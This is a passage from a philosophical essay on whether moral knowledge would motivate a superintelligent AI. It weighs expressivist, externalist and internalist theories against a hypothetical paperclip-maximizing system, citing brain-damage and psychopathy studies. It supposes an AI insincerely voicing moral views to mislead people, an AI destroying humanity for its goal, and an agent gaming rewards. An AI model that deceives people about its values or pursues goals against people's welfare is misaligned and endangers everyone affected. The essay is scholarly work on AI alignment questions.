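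The appeal to a normal constitution raises a problem if machines can copy themselves. A paperclip system that made a trillion copies of itself might become the statistically normal kind of mind. Kurth notes that Gibbard leaves open whether "normal" refers to what is normal in the actual world, and asks what we should say if Caligulas outnumbered everyone else. If "normal" refers to how people actually are, the system would not become a trustworthy judge of how to live, however many copies it made.

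### What the paperclip system's sentence expresses

Expressivists can allow that the paperclip system could exist, since nothing in their account prevents a superb planner from having paperclips as its only final goal. But they will deny that it sincerely judges killing to be wrong, because a sincere judgement requires some opposition to killing and the system has none. If it says "killing people is wrong" to report how people use the word, it is making a true statement about people rather than a moral judgement. If it says this to make us believe that it shares our opposition to killing, it is insincere.

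The system can still understand the sentence. It can know exactly which attitude the sentence expresses, when people utter it, and how they will react, just as an atheist can know what a prayer is for without praying. The system lacks an attitude, which need not make it worse at predicting or planning. So this gives expressivists no reason to reject the no-extra-difficulty form of the thesis.

On Gibbard's account, the system may still judge what it *ought* to do. Such judgements are like plans, and the system makes plans, so it can conclude that it ought to melt down a bridge for the iron. It makes no specifically moral judgements unless it also has plans about guilt and resentment, and a machine might have no such feelings to plan for. Another machine, with a slight aversion to killing, could sincerely judge that killing is wrong and kill anyway.

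Some philosophers combine expressivism with cognitivism. *Expressivism, motivation internalism, and Hume* defends one such view. If a moral judgement consists of both a belief and an attitude, the paperclip system could have the belief without the attitude. Its behaviour would be the same whether we called this part of a moral judgement or no moral judgement at all.

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes stricter conditions for saying that an AI has an ethics of its own. The AI must be able to work out which moral principles to follow, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu defines these as capacities, without requiring human feelings or consciousness. The paperclip system might meet the reasoning condition, but it fails the condition about intention. Lu also argues that current language models do not reason morally, because they produce moral sentences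 by predicting text and cannot derive their own principles. An expressivist would instead ask whether a model has any state that works like opposition to the acts it calls wrong, and knowing how it produces sentences does not settle that question.

### Whether the system disagrees with us

If the paperclip system makes no moral judgement, it is unclear whether we disagree with it about anything. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons's thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth, helps to separate the possibilities. They aimed it at a form of realism on which "right" refers to whatever natural property causally regulates people's use of the word. Suppose that on Earth this property has to do with good consequences. Twin Earth is much like Earth, but its people are more prone to guilt and less to sympathy, and their use of "right" tracks conformity to certain rules, whatever the consequences.

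Suppose someone from each planet considers whether to break a promise in order to save several lives. The Earthling says it is right, and the Twin Earthling says it isn't. On the realist theory, both may be speaking truly about different properties, and they disagree no more than two people who use "bank" for a riverside and for a business. Horgan and Timmons expect us to think that they really do disagree. Expressivists can explain this disagreement by saying that each speaker uses "right" to settle what to do, and that the two have settled it in opposite ways.

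We can replace the Twin Earthlings with machines that use "wrong" for any waste of iron and avoid and punish whatever they call wrong. Such a machine might say that leaving a city standing is wrong. Expressivists can count this as a moral disagreement with us, or at least something close to one, because the word has the same practical role for the machine as for us. The paperclip system, by contrast, utters the same sentence that we do, so any disagreement must be between our plans and its plans.

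Gibbard's theory has room for this, because he thinks we can plan for being in someone else's situation. If we plan for being a superintelligence that could turn a city into paperclips, we plan to leave the city alone, while the system plans to use it. Daskal objects that with someone like Mortis the disagreement disappears once we take his mental constitution into account. We and the system might likewise agree that each of us plans correctly *given our own constitution*. Kurth replies that Gibbard openly accepts limits of this kind, and that demanding more assumes expressivism is false. Gibbard thinks discussing how to live has a point only among beings whose reactions are similar enough. If a machine shares none of our reactions, there may be little point in calling our conflict with it a disagreement, just as we don't usually say that farmers and locusts disagree when they want different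 things to happen to the same field.

Some realists, like expressivists, may be able to explain disagreement. Streumer (2025) argues in *Quasi-Realism for Realists* that some realists can copy the quasi-realists' moves to answer the charge that, on their view, two conflicting judgements can both be true. Moral Twin Earth is weak evidence for the orthogonality thesis. The thought experiment describes communities with different basic commitments and no factual errors, but it leaves open whether such commitments could survive at every level of intelligence.

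### Hare's argument from moral language to utilitarianism

Some forms of expressivism may not be compatible with the orthogonality thesis. The most important test case is R. M. Hare, whom Daskal counts as an expressivist "on some readings". Hare denied that moral judgements describe moral facts but still argued that they commit us to a particular morality.

Hare called his theory prescriptivism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he held that "you ought to do it" entails the command "do it", and that to assent sincerely to an ought-judgement is to have an overriding desire for the act. Hare thus connects judgement and motivation more tightly than Gibbard does. On his view, people do what they judge they ought to do unless they are psychologically incapable of it or are using "ought" in a weakened sense, as when they put it in inverted commas. Hare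 also held that moral judgements are universalizable, so if I say that I ought to do something, I must say the same of anyone in a relevantly similar situation.

Hare combined these two features in an example about debt. Adam owes money to Ben, Ben owes money to Clara, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. Ben can decide to put Adam in prison. But if he says that he *ought* to, he must accept that Clara ought to put him in prison too, and he is unlikely to want that. The argument still applies if Ben has no debts, because he must consider what should happen if he were in Adam's position.

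In 1963 Hare allowed that a "fanatic" could escape this argument. Someone might be so devoted to the ideal of making debtors suffer that he would accept prison himself. The paperclip system would be a fanatic in this sense, because its goal does not refer to any individual. It would prescribe that anyone, itself included, should become paperclips whenever that increased the total. On this version of Hare's theory, it could sincerely say that everyone ought to maximize paperclips, and act accordingly.

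Hare later tried to close this escape, most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). On his view, to judge what ought to be done, I must prescribe for every position I might occupy. He argued that in thinking of a position as possibly *mine*, I already give weight to the preferences of the person in it, as if they were my own. Ideals count only as preferences, weighted by their strength and by how many people hold them. The result is a form of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy preferences as far as possible.

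If the paperclip system made moral judgements in this sense, it would have to weigh its desire for paperclips against the desire of billions of people to stay alive. It would normally have to spare them. But on Hare's theory, an enormously intense preference for paperclips, or one shared by a trillion copies of the machine, might outweigh the preferences of humanity.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers doubted whether the meanings of words like "ought" and "I" could support such a specific morality. Even if they can, an amoralist can escape Hare's argument by making no moral judgements at all. Ben can say "I will put Adam in prison" without adding that he ought to. The paperclip system can likewise plan without ever considering what it ought to do in Hare's sense, and its intelligence does not force it to consider this. Hare's theory is therefore compatible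 with the orthogonality thesis, but only because moral language is optional.

Elstein's *Prescriptions and Universalizability* (2013) defends Hare by arguing that universalizability comes from our inescapable nature as agents and not just from our moral concepts. If this is right, the paperclip system cannot avoid the requirement by avoiding moral words, because it is still an agent. It might still *violate* the requirement, so the argument would refute the orthogonality thesis only if a superintelligence had to honour whatever it was committed to as an agent. Elstein is an expressivist, so someone could reject the thesis on these grounds without believing in the moral facts that realists defend.

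### Whether non-cognitivism entails the orthogonality thesis

A stronger claim is that non-cognitivism entails the orthogonality thesis. The argument is that attitudes and goals are not true or false in the way descriptions are, so no discovery could show them to be false. A more intelligent agent will find better means to its ends, and may notice that some of its ends conflict, but it has no other reason to change them.

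The argument shows at most that intelligence would not change an agent's goals by revealing moral facts. Intelligence and goals could still be connected in some other way. Perhaps any sufficiently intelligent mind would come to dislike suffering, without reaching that attitude by inference. In that case non-cognitivism would still be true, because the dislike would be an attitude, but the orthogonality thesis would be false.

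Hare suggested one way this might happen. He claimed that I have not fully represented another person's situation to myself unless I feel her preference as intensely as she does. If so, an AI that fully understood a woman's wish not to die would acquire a wish that she not die, before making any moral judgement. But the paperclip system needs only to predict what she will do, and we often predict people's behaviour without sharing their desires. A poker player can know how badly his opponent wants to win without wanting him to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that we act on many preferences without feeling them, so in those cases there may be no feeling to reproduce. Even if the system did acquire her wish, it might want paperclips more.

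Gibbard's account of where morality came from suggests a weaker connection. He speculates that natural selection gave humans guilt and resentment because we are a social species, and that we evolved to control these feelings by talking about them. If people could build highly intelligent machines only by putting them through a similar history, those machines might develop similar feelings. This would count against the likelihood form of the thesis, but not the possibility form.

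Adding the Humean theory to non-cognitivism strengthens the argument, since beliefs and desires are then distinct and no set of beliefs guarantees a particular desire. But intelligence may involve more than having beliefs. It might require curiosity, for example, or a way of learning that also shapes what the learner wants. To complete the argument, a non-cognitivist needs a further premise very close to the orthogonality thesis itself, namely that intelligence neither requires nor excludes any particular final goals, apart from exceptions like those Armstrong allows.

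## Externalism: the amoralist who knows what is right and does not care

Externalists hold that moral judgement and motivation are only contingently connected. They say that the paperclip system can sincerely judge that killing is wrong, and may even know it, whereas expressivists deny that it can make this judgement. Externalists thus remove the inconsistency in Smith's puzzle by giving up judgement internalism. Philosophers also use "externalism" for a separate view, that people can have reasons to do things they have no desire to do.

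Externalists accept that moral beliefs usually motivate people. The philosopher David Brink, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, calls their motivational force "a matter of contingent psychological fact". If sympathy is a deep feature of human psychology, as Hume thought, most people will have some desire to do what they think morality requires. We can then rely on moral beliefs to motivate people without supposing that they must. In the same way, nearly everyone who believes a mushroom is poisonous avoids eating it, but they do so because they want to live.

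### The argument from amoralists

Brink's main argument for externalism, in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), concerns the amoralist, someone who appears to make moral judgements but is not moved by them at all. We can imagine a man who regards a demand as a real moral demand, not just a convention, and still does not care about it. Brink argues that if such a man is conceivable, it is possible to judge an act right without any motivation to do it. Judgement internalism claims that moral judgement necessarily motivates, so one possible case is enough to show that it is false.

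Amoralists need not be cruel, or indifferent all their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who works for twenty years to help the sick and poor because she thinks she morally ought to. She then concludes she has done enough and loses her motivation, but still thinks she ought to go on. She isn't depressed, and she seems to mean the same thing by "ought" as she always did.

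In *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation* (1999), Sigrún Svavarsdóttir tries to make the argument depend less on what we find conceivable. She imagines Patrick, who could help a politically persecuted stranger with almost no sacrifice. Virginia, who has risked her own social position to help such a person, tells Patrick that he is morally obligated to help. He agrees, but says that he can't be bothered, and later shows no regret. The form of internalism that Svavarsdóttir attacks, which Skorupski (2001) quotes and also rejects, already makes an exception for people with general motivational disorders, but nothing in the story suggests that Patrick has one.

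Svavarsdóttir asks what explains Patrick's behaviour. He might be insincere, he might have a faint moral motivation that always loses to other motives, or he might sincerely judge that he ought to help without caring. Internalists must exclude this last explanation whatever else we learn about him. She argues that anyone who excludes an explanation that is not obviously defective must justify the exclusion, and that internalists can justify theirs only by assuming internalism. Wallace (2001) finds this persuasive, although he favours a different form of internalism, which concerns people who are rational and deliberate correctly.

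In *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, Danielle Bromwich replies with a story about Patrick's twin sister, Patricia, who agrees that she ought to help the strangers and then helps them. Externalists must rule out the explanation that her judgement necessarily motivated her, so Bromwich concludes that the burden of proof now falls on them. But the two cases are not quite parallel. Both sides can agree that Patricia made a sincere judgement and was motivated, but they disagree about whether she could have made the same judgement without being motivated, and observing her can't settle that. In Patrick's case, they disagree about what is actually going on in his mind.

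Zangwill (2008), in *The indifference argument*, thinks that externalists have relied too heavily on examples of people who do not care about morality at all. He argues that if motivation were part of moral belief, its strength should depend on how confidently the belief is held. Two people who were equally sure that they ought to repay a debt would then have equally strong moral motivation to repay it, even if one had a stronger desire to keep the money. In fact, people with similar moral beliefs seem to care about morality to different degrees, and the same person can care more at some times than at others.

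He also describes a mercenary he met on holiday, who insisted that his work was really wrong, not just what people call wrong, but was not very concerned about it. Internalists might say that the mercenary was mistaken about his own beliefs, or that he cared more than he realised. Zangwill compares this reply to the claim that every apparently unselfish act has a hidden selfish motive.

An internalist can reply that judgement internalism requires only some motivation, not motivation in proportion to confidence, and that the mercenary may have had a little. But cases like this still weaken the argument from moral knowledge. If two people can be equally certain that killing is wrong while one cares much less, then a machine could become more certain of moral truths without caring more.

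### Moral realism without moral machines

Externalism allows a philosopher to accept both moral realism and the orthogonality thesis. Brink, Railton and Richard Boyd are all externalists who hold that moral facts are natural facts. On a very simple version of this view, wrongness is the property of causing needless suffering. The paperclip system could discover this, work out which acts have the property, and answer every moral question correctly, yet have no desire to avoid such acts. The first three premises of the argument from moral knowledge would then be true, and only the claim that moral knowledge necessarily motivates would have to be false.

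The moral facts need not be natural facts either. Russ Shafer-Landau, an externalist, thinks they are not. He also rejects the Humean theory, because he thinks a moral belief *can* motivate someone without the help of a desire, though exhaustion, depression or a strong contrary impulse may prevent it. The orthogonality thesis therefore does not presuppose that morality is subjective or that there are no moral truths. Its defenders can say that the paperclip system acts wrongly and mean it as literally as any realist does.

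However, externalism does not imply the orthogonality thesis, and neither does expressivism. High intelligence might always come with sympathy for others, even if moral beliefs played no part in causing that sympathy.

### Judging in inverted commas

The best-known internalist reply to the argument from amoralists comes from Hare. We sometimes use a moral word in inverted commas, to report other people's standards. Faraci and McPherson (2017), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, give the example of someone who writes that "justice" in her area involves a remarkable number of public beatings, without calling the beatings just herself. An internalist can say that amoralists always use moral words this way. On this reading, when Patrick agrees that he has an "obligation" to help, he means only that people would call it one.

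Brink objects that this does not take the amoralist seriously. An amoralist may have unusual moral views, and so not seem to be repeating what others think. Lenman (1999), in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, answers that an amoralist may think he understands a society's moral code better than the people who live by it, just as an atheist may think he interprets Scripture better than believers do. This explanation fails if the amoralist's views have almost nothing to do with anyone's code, but Lenman thinks we would then struggle to see what he was talking about.

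In *The Moral Problem*, Smith defends the internalist position by comparing the amoralist to a woman who has been blind from birth but uses colour words reliably. A device lets her feel through her skin how surfaces reflect light, so she calls tomatoes red and grass green as accurately as anyone else. Some philosophers think she still does not fully grasp what "red" means, because that requires the appropriate visual experiences. If so, using a word accurately is not enough to master it, and an amoralist could use "right" accurately without mastering it. Smith concludes that amoralists "try to make moral judgements but fail" (quoted in Bromwich).

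An externalist can accept what Smith says about colour and still ask why *motivation* should be what the amoralist's understanding lacks. The blind woman fairly clearly lacks knowledge of what red things look like. It is less clear what the amoralist lacks, unless we assume that understanding "right" involves being moved. The comparison also works poorly for people who once cared. Someone who loses her sight at forty still knows what "red" means, so the woman who gave up her aid work should still know what "ought" means. The paperclip system, which has never cared about morality, is more like the woman who was blind from birth.

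Bromwich offers a more general defence of internalism. She thinks externalists assume that people who can correctly sort acts into right and wrong must understand moral judgements. She borrows an example from Tyler Burge to show that sorting is not enough. Albert can pick out sofas as well as anyone, but he has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects, and that most would collapse if people sat on them. He applies the word "sofa" to the right things without understanding what a sofa is.

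Bromwich admits that an amoralist need not hold a strange theory of this kind and may agree with everything people ordinarily say about morality. She argues only that externalists need to defend their assumption about understanding, and does not claim to have proved internalism. The example is also a poor model for the paperclip system. Albert's mistake gives him false expectations about what will happen when someone sits down, and a superintelligence would be unlikely to keep a mistake like that. If the system fails to understand "wrong", it must do so in a way that does not affect its predictions.

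### A planet of amoralists

Lenman also objects to externalism because a whole society of amoralists seems absurd. He imagines a planet called Amorality, where "moral scientists" work in university departments to discover the moral facts. They are better at this than we are and find the subject very interesting, but nobody on the planet ever acts on the results. Lenman thinks this story should make sense if externalism were true. He adds that not everyone could use "good" in the inverted-commas sense, because if everyone meant only "what other people call good", the phrase would ultimately refer to nothing.

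Faraci and McPherson suggest that the story may seem absurd for a different reason. Perhaps ethical facts concern things like prudence and cooperation. It would be hard to imagine a society that cared about none of these, and stranger still if that society developed a vocabulary for tracking them. An externalist can therefore explain why the planet seems so odd without accepting that moral beliefs must motivate. Lenman anticipates roughly this kind of appeal to human nature and replies that it would make the individual amoralist look just as odd. But one person who does not care can learn moral words from people who do, so the externalist has some reason to treat the two cases differently.

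Some philosophers respond to stories like Lenman's by accepting internalism only for whole communities. On this view, moral words must normally go with motivation among the people who use them, but individual speakers can be exceptions. If the paperclip system belonged to our linguistic community, it could judge that killing is wrong and be unmoved. On a strict version, it might stop making moral judgements once it had killed everyone who cared about them. This would change how we should describe the machine without changing anything it did.

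### The fetishism argument

Smith also argues that externalists cannot explain why the motivation of good and strong-willed people reliably changes when they change their minds about what is right. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, sets out the argument with the example of someone who has always voted for a libertarian party. A friend convinces her that it is right to vote for the social democrats, and she becomes motivated to do so. Internalists can say that the new judgement brings the new motivation with it, whereas externalists need a separate desire to explain the change.

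The phrase "a desire to do what is right" can mean two things. Read *de re*, it means that a person wants to do particular things she thinks are right, such as helping her friends, though their rightness need not be part of what she wants. Read *de dicto*, it means that she wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. The voter's old desire to support the libertarians was *de re*, and cannot explain why she now wants to vote for someone else, whereas a *de dicto* desire can, since she now thinks voting for the social democrats will satisfy it.

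Smith objects that good people care directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of their families, rather than being motivated by a *de dicto* desire to do what is right. Suppose a man can save either his wife or a stranger, and wants to save his wife only because he believes it is right and wants to do what is right. He seems to care about the wrong thing. Smith calls this kind of motivation "a fetish or moral vice" and concludes that externalism must be false, because it requires good people to have this vice.

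Lillehammer denies that such motivation is always a vice. He describes a woman who is temporarily tired of her husband and meets someone charming at a party. For the moment she does not care about her husband's feelings, but she thinks an affair would be wrong, and her standing desire to do what is right stops her from having one. In another example, a father learns that his son is a murderer who will be executed if the father informs the police. He informs them because he thinks it is right. We would hardly think better of him if he also had a direct desire to send his son to his death.

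Good people can have more than one kind of moral motive. Svavarsdóttir argues that someone who wants to be moral can also care directly about her friends. Such a person might first help a stranger because she thinks she ought to, and later come to care about him for his own sake.

Externalists can explain many changes of motivation without any *de dicto* desire. Strandberg (2007), in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, gives the example of a woman who refuses to give money to beggars because she thinks they will spend it on drugs. She believes that helping people in need makes an action right, and she also wants to help them. When she learns that the beggars will not buy drugs, she concludes that giving them money is right and becomes motivated to do it. Her desire to help stays the same, and only her belief about how to satisfy it changes.

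This explanation does not work as it stands if she changes her mind about what *makes* actions right. Perhaps she used to think that what mattered was people's ability to look after themselves, and now thinks it is whether they get help when they need it. Strandberg suggests she may already have had some desire to help people in need, but accepts that this will not be true in every case. In the remaining cases, an externalist can appeal to a desire to do what is right. Lillehammer's examples suggest there is nothing wrong with this desire, especially when someone's values have only just changed.

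Faraci and McPherson add that a mixture of ordinary motives, including kindness, respect and the wish to act justifiably, would also explain why moral motivation sometimes fails. They report that vegan philosophers often meet people who say they are convinced that they ought to be vegan but are not motivated to be. We tend to believe these people, since it can be hard to connect emotionally with the suffering of distant animals. If their judgements are sincere, the connection between judgement and motivation is less reliable than Smith's argument requires.

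Even if Smith is right, his argument starts from how *good and strong-willed* people change, and the paperclip system is not good. On an externalist account, it has neither a desire to do what is right nor any of the ordinary concerns that usually lead people to do it. If it changed its mind about which acts were wrong, it might answer moral questions differently, but its plans would stay the same unless the change affected the number of paperclips.

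### Whether internalism predicts what a machine will do

Externalists and internalists describe the paperclip system differently, but they need not predict different behaviour. Dung uses this point to answer the argument that moral realism and internalism together would make a superintelligence moral. He says that internalism is a conceptual claim about when we can justifiably say that someone has made a moral judgement, not "an empirical hypothesis about the likely causal effects of moral judgements". Strong internalists do not usually deny that a professor of moral philosophy could write excellent papers but have no motivation to do what she says she ought to do. They deny that she genuinely judges that she ought to do it, perhaps because she uses moral words in the inverted-commas sense or lacks the relevant concepts.

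Dung argues that, on either explanation, the amoralist's apparent judgements fail to count because they do not play the right role in motivating her, which has nothing to do with her intelligence. The same would be true of a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies that it is not making a sincere moral judgement, but not that it will stop, which Dung calls "not comforting".

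An analogy from the philosopher Jon Tresan, which Faraci and McPherson discuss, supports Dung's reply. We can call any belief that someone holds on a Tuesday a "Tuesday belief". People necessarily have Tuesday beliefs only on Tuesdays, but we learn nothing special from this about how the beliefs work. Perhaps a belief similarly counts as a moral judgement only when some motivation accompanies it. Tresan argues that the usual considerations for judgement internalism support only a version without the metaethical implications philosophers typically draw from it. Zangwill makes a related point by defining "yoral" judgements, which include motivation, and "zoral" judgements, which do not. We would still need evidence to find out which kind people or machines actually make.

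Dung's reply is less decisive if internalism is more than a rule about what to call a judgement. Someone could argue that a superintelligence would have genuine moral knowledge and, because such knowledge always motivates, would be motivated by it. Dung instead infers from the machine's lack of motivation that it lacks genuine moral judgement. Internalism is compatible with both arguments. To choose between them, we need to know whether a machine could be superintelligent without the kind of moral knowledge that always motivates.

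A machine that knows what is right and does not care could probably still be superintelligent, because lacking only the motivation need not make it any worse at predicting or planning. This reason is weaker if being unmoved is a sign that the machine has missed something. Some anti-Humeans believe this about people, but to rule out such a machine they would have to show that a superintelligence could not miss the same thing.

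Universal internalism poses a different problem, which Dung's reply does not fully answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes judgement internalism, which gives a condition for being a moral judgement, from existence internalism, which gives a condition for actually being good or right. Universal internalism is a strong form of existence internalism, on which everyone who grasps a moral fact is moved by it. This is a claim about how moral facts affect people, not about which of their mental states to call judgements.

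Whether universal internalism rules out the paperclip system depends on what "grasp" means. If it only means being able to answer questions about goodness correctly and use the answers in reasoning, Dung's professor and the paperclip system both grasp moral facts, so universal internalism implies that both would be moved by them. Then the paperclip system as described could not exist, whatever we called its mental states. If "grasp" also includes being moved, Dung can reply as before that the system does not grasp moral facts and does not need to. But universal internalism is then close to trivial, because it means only that everyone who is moved by moral facts is moved by them.

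Dung also claims that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, one must show that certain final goals are a *precondition* for having or learning certain abilities, but this is too narrow. If understanding moral facts inevitably *caused* every mind to adopt moral goals, no superintelligence could understand those facts and keep an immoral goal, even though it had not needed moral goals to learn them. A better answer to universal internalism is to deny that any facts have this effect. Most philosophers deny it, and moral realists need not accept that such facts exist.

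Evidence from existing machines does not settle the matter. Dung points out that programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a numerical reward, can become very good at pursuing pointless goals. A program playing a video game may move in circles indefinitely because doing so collects points. This suggests that skill and goals can vary independently, at least in simple settings. But such a program has no moral knowledge, so it cannot show how that knowledge would affect a machine that had it. Dung also leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of real-world problems whatever reward it was trained on.

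### Knowing what people want

People who discuss AI risk often say that an AI could know what we want and not care. The phrase comes from the title of Rob Bensinger's essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013), which answers the suggestion that a superintelligence would be safe because it would understand what we meant by our instructions. Bensinger replies that understanding what we meant does not give a machine the goal of doing it. A machine carelessly told to make people smile might know that we did not want it to paralyse their faces, and do so anyway. Zangwill uses nearly the same words about his mercenary, who "knows but doesn't care", but what the mercenary knows is that his work is wrong.

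Knowing what people value is different from knowing what is right. An anthropologist can know that a society values revenge without concluding that revenge is right. The society might be mistaken about morality, and the anthropologist would still know what it values even if there were no moral truths. Hare called such reports "inverted commas" judgements, and even the strictest judgement internalist agrees that people can make them without being motivated to act on them.

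Bensinger's formula is therefore compatible with every theory of moral judgement considered so far. The claim that an AI could know what is *right* and not care is more controversial. Externalists can accept it as it stands. Plain internalists will say that such an AI knows only what people call "right", though they can still expect it to kill people to make paperclips.

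## Evidence from patients, surveys and language models on judging without being moved

Most of the amoralists in this debate are imaginary, and philosophers disagree about whether their stories make sense. A real person who sincerely judged that an act was wrong, yet had no motivation at all to avoid it, would settle that disagreement and show that plain judgement internalism is false. Conditional internalism could survive, because the person might not meet its condition.

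The orthogonality thesis depends much less on such evidence. It concerns which agents are possible, so it could be true even if moral judgements had moved every human who ever lived. A real amoralist who knew what was right and did not care would still help defenders of the thesis, because he would show that premise 4 of the argument from moral knowledge, that such knowledge always motivates, is false.

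### Patients with frontal brain damage

The philosopher Adina Roskies argues that real amoralists exist. Her paper *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003) concerns people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. One such patient, whom researchers call EVR, was a successful professional with a happy marriage and two children. After he was diagnosed with a serious illness in 1975, surgeons removed part of his frontal lobes. His intelligence remained high, but he planned badly, could no longer cope with his work and went through two divorces.

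According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Roskies's case, these patients do well on tests of intelligence and reasoning and make much the same moral claims as other people. But they do not reliably act as other people do. They also lack the change in the skin's electrical conductance that emotionally charged stimuli normally produce. Roskies takes this as evidence that they are unmotivated, and calls them a "walking counterexample" to internalism. She argues that internalists cannot avoid the objection by exempting people who are practically irrational, because if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, the exemption makes internalism true by definition.

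The evidence that these patients have *no* moral motivation is fairly weak. Internalism requires only some motivation, and a missing skin response does not show that a patient has no inclination to return a lost wallet. Their difficulties also extend well beyond morality, as EVR's poor planning shows, so they may have general trouble acting on their decisions. Patients injured as adults are not usually violent, unlike some injured in early life. Perhaps the moral judgements of those injured as adults still restrain them, or they are only following old habits. Roskies herself wrote in 2007 that the evidence was inconclusive, because nobody had yet done the best-designed tests.

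Their moral judgements may not be normal either. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested six patients with damage to this area on both sides of the brain. The patients were unusually willing to endorse harming one person to benefit others when the harm was direct and unpleasant, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. This does not show that they make no moral judgements, since unusual moral views are still moral views.

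Internalists have replied in several ways. Kennett and Fine suggest that the patients lack moral concepts, or use moral words in Hare's inverted-commas sense, or are motivated after all. Michael Cholbi accepts that the patients understand moral concepts, reason well and are unmoved, but doubts that they believe what they say. A patient may be reasoning only hypothetically, working out that if enslaving people is wrong then selling them is wrong too, without believing that either is wrong.

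Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answers that someone who held only conditional claims could not say whether it is wrong to sell human beings, but the patients can, and they give the usual answer. Cholbi also argues from the patients' behaviour that they probably don't believe the act in question is right, because people who believe an act is right are characteristically motivated to do it and the patients are not. Roskies replies that "characteristically" must mean either "always", in which case the argument assumes internalism, or "usually", in which case the patients may be exceptions.

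This seems right as far as it goes. An internalist needs some reason besides the missing motivation to say that the patients lack the belief too. Roskies also compares the patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, who cannot form new memories but keep many old ones. We do not doubt that these people remember their childhoods. She thinks that people who learned moral concepts before their injury likewise keep the concepts and lose only the connection to motivation.

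Roskies's account makes these patients a poor model for the paperclip system, which never cared about morality. She thinks people need the ventromedial cortex to *acquire* moral concepts, which would explain why damage early in life prevents people from learning them. A machine that never had anything like moral feelings might therefore be more like a patient with early damage. But her account describes how human brains learn, and a machine might learn the same concepts in another way.

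### Psychopathic offenders

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. Many philosophers cite psychopaths as possible amoralists. The title of a 2010 paper by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, almost defines an amoralist.

They compared 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital with 35 men who had no convictions. Each man answered 21 dilemmas about harming someone for a greater benefit. In seven of these the harm was impersonal, such as flipping a switch to divert a trolley towards one person and away from five. In the other 14 it was personal, as in the footbridge case. All three groups accepted impersonal harm more often than personal harm. The groups did not differ significantly on the dilemmas or on a questionnaire that asked how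 important it is to keep promises or not to steal.

The results support the paper's title less well than one might expect. The study included only 14 psychopaths, so it could easily have missed a real difference between them and the comparison groups. In four of the 11 dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, the share of psychopaths who accepted it was 20 to 40 percentage points higher than in the comparison groups. The dilemmas are also hard cases on which ordinary people disagree, so answering them in the usual way is not quite the same as knowing that murder is wrong. The experiment did not measure whether the men cared. Cima and colleagues inferred that they didn't care from their crimes and from other evidence of weak emotional responses, but a man who commits a murder may still have had some motivation not to.

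The wording is also a problem, because the men answered the question "Would you X?", which asks what they would do and not whether it would be right. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked both questions. They gave ten moral dilemmas to 102 French students, 91 of them women. In one, poisonous fumes are heading for 53 hospital patients, and the ventilation system can divert the fumes to a room where one patient is asleep. The students said whether doing so was acceptable and whether they would do it, then filled in a questionnaire about psychopathic traits.

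Students with more of these traits were more likely to say that they *would* sacrifice one person to save many, but were not detectably more likely to call it acceptable. The effect on choice came from the traits that involve shallow emotion. A ten-point increase on that part of the questionnaire raised the odds of choosing the sacrifice by about half.

If this result holds up, it shows that people's judgements can differ from what they say they would do. However, the relation between choice and the total psychopathy score was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). The students were not psychopaths, and their "choices" were only answers on paper. Tassy and colleagues suggest that earlier studies conflicted because some asked about judgement and others about choice. They count the Dutch study among those that asked about judgement, but it reports asking "Would you X?", so the wording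 cannot explain as much of the conflict as they think.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined the results of 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual answers to sacrificial dilemmas and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. The second measure, based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, depends on whether people justify their answers by self-interest, convention or general principles. Psychopathy accounts for less than 3% of the variation in answers to the dilemmas and about 1% of the variation in reasoning. Marshall and colleagues conclude that there is "at best modest support" for the common view that psychopaths fail to understand moral principles.

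An internalist can reply that psychopaths give the right answers without having the right concepts. The usual evidence is that they have trouble distinguishing moral rules from conventional ones. Cima and colleagues give the example that most adults think it is worse to hit a waiter than to wear pyjamas to a restaurant, whereas adult psychopaths typically judge the two equally forbidden. Someone who sees no difference between cruelty and bad manners may not mean what we mean by "wrong".

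Later work complicates this evidence. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, Aharoni and colleagues told offenders that exactly half the items on a list were moral violations and asked them to sort the items. Overall psychopathy did not predict worse sorting, although its emotional component did. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in scores. *Psychopaths and blame* suggests that intelligent people can do well by noticing patterns in how others use moral words. A superintelligence would be extremely good at this, so it would probably pass any test of this kind even if it lacked moral concepts in the internalist's sense.

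*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some American online workers whether they found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that more psychopathic people differ from others both in what they accept and in what they think society accepts. If so, they do not simply share everyone else's moral views and ignore them. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports evidence that psychopathic people find moral conflicts less unpleasant than others do, but they could still have some moral motivation.

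None of these studies has found a clear case of someone who sincerely judges that an act is wrong and is not moved at all. But they do show that people who care much less than usual about others can give mostly ordinary answers to moral questions. This casts doubt on premise 5 of the argument from moral knowledge, that moral motivation outweighs every rival motive.

### What ordinary people think

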